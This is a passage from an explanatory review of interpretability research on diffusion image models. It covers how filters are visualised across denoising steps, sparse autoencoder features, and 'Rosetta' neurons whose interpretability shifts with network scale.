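The choice of background image also affects what the filter seems to represent. The partly denoised image is mostly noise in early steps. The finished image is easy to recognise, but it may contain things that weren't there when the filter was active. For example, Yeung and colleagues change the prompt from "cat" to "tiger" during generation. Drawing a filter's region on the finished image could make it seem to match tigers, even though it was active on the cat before the change.

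A compromise is to subtract the noise that the network predicts at that step, which gives a blurred estimate of the finished image. A match with this estimate would show that the filter follows the image content generated so far, while a match with the finished image would show that its activity predicts what comes later. However, segmentation models make more errors on blurred images.

The word "detector" also fits a filter in a diffusion model better than one in a GAN, because at step 20, for example, the diffusion filter receives a partly drawn image. It can respond to a lamp already in the image and also help draw the lamp at the next step. To find out which of these it does, or whether it does both, researchers would need to ablate the filter at individual steps as well as throughout sampling, because later steps can restore what one step removes.

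### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder replaces the filter axes with directions learned from the activations. *TIDE* gives the usual motive, which is superposition: a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so single units end up serving several features. Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

h = S(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂h + b₂

S keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible. Each number in h is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the original space. Yeung and colleagues learn 3,840 features from 1,280 channels, and about 50 of those features are active at a time.

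In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only a few steps. They switched single features on and off during generation and saw interpretable changes in the image. *Revelio* (2024) extended the approach to several diffusion architectures, layers and steps, and *TIDE* (2025) extended it to diffusion models built from transformers.

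According to Yeung and colleagues, some researchers train one autoencoder per step, Surkov and colleagues reuse one trained at a single step, and *TIDE* uses one autoencoder for all steps, with the step as an extra input. Yeung and colleagues instead give each feature one activation per position for the whole sequence of steps. They record activations at six of the 50 steps and predict each from the previous one. Since this simple prediction explains 67% of the variance, they train the autoencoder on the first recorded activation and the prediction errors.

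They compared the result with an autoencoder trained on the unprocessed sequences. With their method, 64% of features were concentrated mostly on one transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% for the other autoencoder. To test whether this timing was meaningful, they changed the prompt at one of four known points and used the five features that changed most to identify that point. This worked 60% of the time with their method and 25% of the time with the other autoencoder, which is the same as guessing.

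With learned features, the pictures still depend on the choice of axes. The two autoencoders received the same activations but learned different features because their training objectives differed. The new features reconstruct only 47% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for the other autoencoder, so any set of pictures based on the new features misses more than half of the variance.

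Yeung and colleagues still illustrate features with top samples and heatmaps. The top samples for one late feature all show necklaces on display busts, so it could match necklaces, busts or jewellery displays, the same ambiguity as with lamp shades. The heatmap has only 8×8 cells for an image 512 pixels wide, so each cell covers 64×64 pixels. It shows how closely the activation's direction matches the feature's, regardless of strength, so a weak activation can look as bright as a strong one.

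Sparsity makes the area outside the highlight easier to interpret. An average feature is inactive at nearly 99% of positions, so a picture can highlight everywhere it is active without choosing a quantile. But the names people give features still depend on which examples they see, and Yeung and colleagues say that the meaning and causal role of their features remain open. Surkov and colleagues give stronger causal evidence because they changed the features and observed the resulting images.

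### Single neurons in larger diffusion models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether single units remain interpretable as networks grow. It covers language and vision models, including diffusion models that generate an image in one step, so researchers don't have to choose which step to visualise. The units are transformer neurons, which in the vision models have one activation per image patch, so researchers can draw them the same way as convolutional filters.

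They looked for neurons with counterparts in separately trained networks. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model, passed them through a second network that analyses images, and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across the two networks. They kept a pair if each neuron was the other's best match, and called these Rosetta neurons.

The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by about 60%. But DINOv3, a newer image-analysis network, showed no clear trend.

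Dravid and colleagues then showed GPT-5.4 each neuron's top 20 images with their heatmaps and asked whether the neuron responded to a single coherent visual feature. In diffusion models and two families of image-analysis networks, the share judged coherent rose with network size among Rosetta neurons and fell among other neurons. Choosing neurons that have a counterpart in another network may therefore be useful when visualising a large generator. Most neurons would have no such counterpart, and their pictures would probably be harder to interpret.

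These judgements share the pictures' weakness because they also rest on top-activating images. To check how much this mattered, Dravid and colleagues repeated the test with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images. The more images GPT-5.4 was given, the fewer neurons it judged coherent, though the rates began to level off at around 20 images. The gap between Rosetta and other neurons stayed about the same. The comparison between the two groups is therefore more reliable than either group's rate. A row of 10 images is also likely to make a neuron look more coherent than a row of 20 would.

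Even 50 images are just the top 0.1% of the 50,000, so this check provides little evidence about moderate activations. Dravid and colleagues also rank images by a neuron's average activation over all patches instead of its peak, which favours images where the neuron is active over a large area.

In a further test, GPT-5.4 was given the top 20 images for neurons in an image-analysis network and had to predict which of ten new images would activate each neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was fairly easy, because five of the new images ranked just below the top 20 and the other five came from the bottom half. Images from the middle of the range would better test whether the description fits the neuron's ordinary activity.
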